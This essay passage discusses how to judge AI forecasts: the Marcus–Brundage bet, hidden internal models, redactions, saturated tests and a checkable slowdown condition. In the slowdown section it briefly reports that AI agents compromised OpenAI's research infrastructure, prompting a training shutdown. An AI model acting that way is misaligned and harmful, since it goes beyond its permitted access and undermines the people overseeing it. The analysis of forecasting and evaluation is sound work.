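Two of the tasks need an expert's skill: writing a persuasive legal brief without made-up cases, and reliably producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description. The last four would challenge the best people alive: writing Pulitzer-caliber books and Oscar-caliber screenplays, making Nobel-caliber discoveries, and converting published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

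If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage should have been more than 91% sure of winning. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance. Marcus added a note asking readers not to infer his own beliefs from the odds.

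The two men closed several loopholes. Using ten separate systems, one for each task, doesn't count, though some tailoring is allowed. Each task should take no more than roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. The judges can still count something AI could do but nobody has tried, perhaps because there is no money in it, which avoids the trouble with *Montezuma's Revenge*.

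The judges have broad discretion and may take months after the deadline, so no task officially counts as done yet. AI has come closest to the bet's terms in mathematics and coding. It has produced computer-checked versions of its own proofs, including OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, but the bet requires it to convert other people's proofs, and an amendment sets the standard at 20 papers out of 20. A system with a 95% chance of converting each paper correctly would have only a 36% chance of getting all 20 right. In coding, the 16,000-line program that agents rebuilt for METR was long enough, but it was a copy of an existing program, and it is hard to show that any program of that length has no bugs.

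The Navier–Stokes proof might also count as a Nobel-caliber discovery. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, but the bet specifies only the caliber. The cost could be a problem, because OpenAI's agents produced over 100 billion tokens, which would cost more than $1 million at $10 per million tokens. At half that price, the proof might fit within the limit. The judges would also have to decide how much the people who set up the agents had contributed.

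Brundage loses if AI fails more than two of the ten tasks. If the judges reject the books and the screenplays, AI must succeed at all eight others, including the scientific discovery. Marcus could therefore win even in a year when AI automates most AI research, since a SAR doesn't need to write a good screenplay. Both men agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, so sceptics would find a Brundage win much harder to explain away than people with short timelines would find a Marcus win.

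### Hidden models, redactions and saturated tests

Even a well-written rule fails if the judge can't see the system. In October 2025, Altman said that OpenAI had no complete internal system significantly more advanced than its public ones. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had models far more powerful than those they sold, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

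A company could reach SAR in November 2027 and not announce it until the following summer. Anyone who graded the forecasts on 1 January 2028 would count a miss, and the reader from the earlier example would move trust from Ana to Carl when they should do the opposite. The AC milestone is even easier to hide because it depends on a hypothetical choice that no company has to make. To reduce these problems, companies could tell an outside evaluator when they finish training each model and how it scored, and the evaluator could publish the dates and scores six months later. Forecasters would then wait until mid-2028 to grade predictions for 2027.

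Redactions can keep the public from checking an evaluator's conclusions, even when the evaluator has access to a company's data. METR saw much of Anthropic's data on research acceleration, but the public saw little of what persuaded METR. OpenAI wants the law to require companies to track their progress towards self-improving AI in public, but it also wants to protect proprietary information. These aims are compatible if the company and the evaluator agree beforehand on a few results to publish regardless of the outcome, such as the number of projects passed. Otherwise, the company could decide after seeing the results and would be tempted to publish only the flattering ones.

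Tests can also become too easy. In October, Metaculus forecasters expected the best score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, to reach 96.5% before 2027. At that level, the test can hardly show whether models are still improving quickly or have stopped. A new test restores the room for improvement but interrupts the trend, as METR found when it replaced some of its tasks. Forecasters making predictions for 2030 should therefore specify what will happen when scores approach the maximum. They could, for instance, name an organization to choose the replacement and require it to run several older models on both tests so that the two scales can be linked.

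### Making the no-slowdown condition checkable

The forecasts for 2027 depend on the pace of AI development, so a slowdown could excuse a miss. The other forecasts mostly lack such a condition. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* made AI Futures Project's dates conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. In November, Lifland and colleagues made a looser assumption of "no substantial deliberate slowdown". A two-week pause would break the August condition but probably not the November one.

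OpenAI had just had such a pause. On 20 July 2026 it discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure and shut down a training service. It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. On 7 August it further restricted its Astra model after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models in the work that OpenAI analyzed fell by 59.2%, but the computing power used for other models grew by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%.

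This was a slowdown in the sense that OpenAI held back its most capable model, but nearly all the chips stayed busy, and researchers found other uses for them. Under the strict August wording, AI Futures Project's condition was already false on the day it published the forecasts, but that isn't a sensible reason to discard them.

Larger slowdowns are now a real possibility. In July, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. On the weekend when OpenAI declared its intern finished, Pachocki called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Dario Amodei also called for a slowdown that month. He opposes a general pause, but in November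 he proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Suppose SAR would have arrived in September 2027, but Amodei's proposal becomes law and three such waits delay it by six to nine months, to between March and June 2028. Its arrival would still show that it had been close. If the government then blocked the last training run, however, SAR might not arrive at all. Ana would say that the slowdown prevented it, Carl would say that it was never coming, and the forecast would be neither confirmed nor refuted.

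The forecasters at AI Futures Project want a slowdown, so success in persuading people would also spare their forecast a test. That is no reason to doubt their sincerity, but it is a good reason to have somebody else decide whether the condition has failed. They could write it like this:

A slowdown has happened if a law, an agreement between governments, or a public commitment by at least two of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI delays the training or internal use of their most capable models by more than 90 days in total. Delays caused by chip shortages, failed training runs, lack of money or one company's safety repairs do not count. An evaluator with access to the companies' computing records decides whether the milestone has been met.

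Two 60-day waits would meet this definition, but a single one would not, and neither would OpenAI's summer pause. One company's decision to stop doesn't count because a rival can carry on, although a forecaster who thinks one company is far ahead might want to count it.

The forecast also needs to state how a delay affects its deadline. Extending the deadline by the length of the delay is better than cancelling the forecast, which would waste most of the evidence. After six months of delays, a forecast for the end of 2027 would come due at the end of June 2028. If the delays exceeded a year, cancelling would make more sense because too much else would have changed. The extension is somewhat generous, since companies would probably do other research while they waited, judging by the summer's figures. But extending the deadline only by the time chips stood idle would be too harsh, because work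 on weaker models does not fully replace work on the best one.

Requiring forecasters to invoke the slowdown condition within 60 days of a slowdown's start would also help, because they couldn't then wait until January 2028 to claim that a restriction from the previous spring had voided their forecasts. They should publish the probability of a slowdown and an overall probability for each milestone, allowing for a slowdown, because the overall forecast can be scored whatever governments do.

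Measurements taken before a slowdown would still be useful. If coding uplift is still near 2 in June 2027 and a law takes effect in July, the law can't explain the low figure. If uplift has reached 5 by then, Carl will have a harder time arguing that the law didn't interrupt anything.
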